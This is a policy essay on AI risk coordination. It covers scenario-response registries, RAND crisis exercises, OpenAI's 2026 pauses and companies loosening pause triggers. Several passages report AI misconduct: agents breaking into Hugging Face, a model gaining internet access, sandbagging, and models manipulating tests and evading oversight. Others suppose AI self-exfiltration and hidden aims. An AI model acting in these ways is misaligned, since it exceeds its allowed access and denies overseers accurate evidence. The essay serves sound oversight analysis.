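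Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argues for stronger commitments in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*. He observes that company frameworks focus on preventing harm and give little guidance on what everyone should do if prevention fails. For example, no framework specifies who should respond if an AI copies itself out of a company's computers but cannot improve itself. In a crisis, companies and governments would have to work out each other's intentions for the first time.

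Mengesha draws on experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. When they don't know where the danger point lies, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. He thinks this happens because each player expects the others to hold back. AI companies don't know where the danger point is either, but they could at least tell one another what they would do as they approached it, even without agreeing on probabilities.

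His proposed Scenario Response Registry would work as follows:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan for every relevant scenario. The plan states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans in a standard format, looks for gaps and clashes, and suggests changes.
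4. Drills and real incidents lead to new scenarios and better plans.

Companies may refuse because a published trigger limits their managers' freedom and weakens their position in negotiations, and a false alarm costs them money and damages their credibility. Mengesha would therefore reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts, while the authority would audit weak plans more often. Companies could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was reached.

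The bond is the hardest part to get right. An authority can confiscate it only if everyone can see that the trigger has been reached, and Anthropic's difficulty with its research threshold suggests that people will often dispute whether it has. A company with money at stake also has a reason to set its triggers high or describe them vaguely. Mengesha acknowledges related dangers, such as companies filing plans they cannot carry out and industry or officials capturing the panel. He would start with a small version in one country, with a few scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

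Rich Girven describes 52 two-hour exercises of this kind at RAND. In each, policymakers, researchers and industry leaders responded to one of nine AI crises. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company says it has already succeeded. In six runs of this scenario, players needed a credible way to check the company's claim and the ability to act quickly. Governments could discover both needs before a crisis and prepare for them, with or without a registry.

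RAND and Mengesha disagree less than they first appear to, because people can commit in advance to a default and still leave room for judgement. OpenAI now has a rule of this kind for its own research. When its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. A government could use the same rule with a deadline of weeks. If a model passed a threshold, training would stop after a set period unless an independent body found it safe to continue. Officials would still judge each case, but training would stop if they failed to decide.

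### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's actions between July and October are the best evidence so far of how quickly an AI company can respond. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then resumed the work in stages.

The next response was prompted by a capability threshold. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. At that level, an AI can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter isolation, monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent, and a pause in any internal use of Astra that did not yet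 meet the new standards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Waiting for that confirmation would have delayed the response by more than three weeks.

On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for safer computing environments. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in a second pause from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a central system can now stop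 a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI has therefore shown that one company can stop within a day and stay stopped for two weeks, but it was less well prepared for what to do next. According to the commentary on the 2025 framework, OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capability, and in August it was still defining and building many of the controls. An incident, rather than a threshold, had prompted the first stop. By the company's own account, its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run that used tools, so it could have missed other warnings.

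The pauses were also short. At METR's rate, task lengths grow by about 9% in two weeks, so OpenAI risked losing little ground to its rivals. Nobody has yet seen a leading company hold back for six months while a competitor overtakes it.

The others did not follow. Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, since the July break-in involved OpenAI's. But the two companies had similar technology and read the evidence differently, and they had not agreed beforehand on what would make both of them stop. They did sign a joint letter on pacing frontier AI development, though Axios noted that neither was stopping development altogether.

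OpenAI has since called for more coordination. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that companies should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that controlling the pace will require both joint action by companies and government intervention. The company has also proposed shared limits that every developer would have to justify passing. The exact threshold is still open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), so the limits cannot yet make any developer act.

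### Signals that models or companies hide

Unlike the sea, an AI model may recognise that it is being measured. The risks OpenAI is studying include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Anthropic warns that its models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and that people may eventually have to treat much of the evidence about a model as suspect. Google watches for models with enough stealth and awareness to get around basic oversight.

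If a model has a hidden ability, the trigger comes late by an unknown amount. For example, if a model can do 160 hours of work but shows only 80, the evaluator is one doubling behind, or 3.6 months at the current rate. A company can look for hidden abilities by testing with more effort, examining the model's internal activity and reading its written reasoning. But The Next Web reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. Repeated low scores therefore deserve less trust as models become more capable.

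Companies can also withhold what they know. The most useful signal of a coming takeoff is how much AI contributes to AI research, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies hold the best data on this. They want each company to record measures such as the share of code and experiments that AI agents complete, in a standard format that it could later share with regulators. This would take little effort now and would be hard to improvise in a crisis. Anthropic promises an outside review if a model passes its research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. But Anthropic decides whether the model has passed the threshold, so it largely decides whether the review takes place.

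### Pressure to loosen the triggers

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to have safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest safeguards set the pace of development, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research. Anthropic now commits to delaying a model that passes its research threshold if the company has clear evidence of a significant lead, or if all competitors near that level have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

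The trigger for a pause does not cover the case in which a rival is close behind and careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it does not commit to doing so. The AI Futures Project expects this kind of race, which is also where people would most want the trigger to work.

Google has a similar exception, which lets it accept weaker security than it recommends if its protection matches that of other models with similar abilities. Suppose three companies have security levels of 4, 3 and 2, and each may match any of the others. All three can then drop to level 2 without breaking a rule, and if a newcomer enters at level 1, they can drop to that level too. Each company can reasonably say that its own model adds little to the existing danger, even as the total danger grows.

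GovAI thinks, on balance, that Anthropic was right to be honest about its limits rather than leave promises in place that it would not follow. An honest conditional promise is useful to governments because it shows what the company cannot do alone. But rewording a promise will not make a company hold to a trigger that puts it at a disadvantage while its rivals ignore it. That requires a law or an agreement that each party can check.

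### Harms that allow no second attempt

People normally improve staged plans by learning from mistakes. The Environment Agency found that it had underestimated how long approvals take, and moved its deadlines. OpenAI found gaps in its monitoring after the July break-in and closed many of them. This works when people can recover from the first failure.

Some failures would leave no chance to learn from them. Nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights or the spread of a disease. If an AI had successfully hidden its aims, seeing it act on them would not be a useful warning. An incident therefore cannot be the trigger for safeguards against these harms, which have to be ready before a model has the relevant ability.

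Responding early enough means acting on weak evidence. Suppose a harm would be 500 times as bad as the pause that prevents it. The pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 0.2%. But if the chance is 1% each time a planner pauses, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false, and people may stop listening. In 2024 Anthropic also judged that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine exactly how much margin a company should leave below a dangerous level.

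Planners can reduce the harm from false alarms by setting a separate trigger for each response. Cutting a model off from the internet causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so a company should do it on slight suspicion. Halting all frontier training is far more disruptive and needs better evidence. OpenAI followed this pattern with Astra, tightening controls when it could not rule out the danger and gathering the evidence for a final rating afterwards.

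### What has to be ready first

A company can leave the decision to pause until the evidence arrives, provided it has already built the means to stop and decided who may use them. It can also wait to choose which models to restrict and for how long. Other responses take too long to begin at the trigger:

- laws that let officials inspect frontier models or order a halt;
- evaluators with the staff, secure access and long tasks they need to test the next generation;
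- protection for model weights against well-resourced states;
- equipment for checking data centres, with its lead time of one to two years;
- agreed measures of how much AI contributes to AI research, and channels for sharing them;
- the legal and administrative groundwork for supporting people who lose their jobs.

A government can make these preparations without deciding now that AI must stop. A legislature could grant the power to halt training but keep it dormant until an independent body declared that a threshold had been passed, and let it lapse after a few years unless legislators voted to renew it. Legislators who doubt that AI will advance quickly would be voting for a power they expect nobody to use. They would still have to agree on who makes the declaration, which is easier before any company has a particular model to defend.
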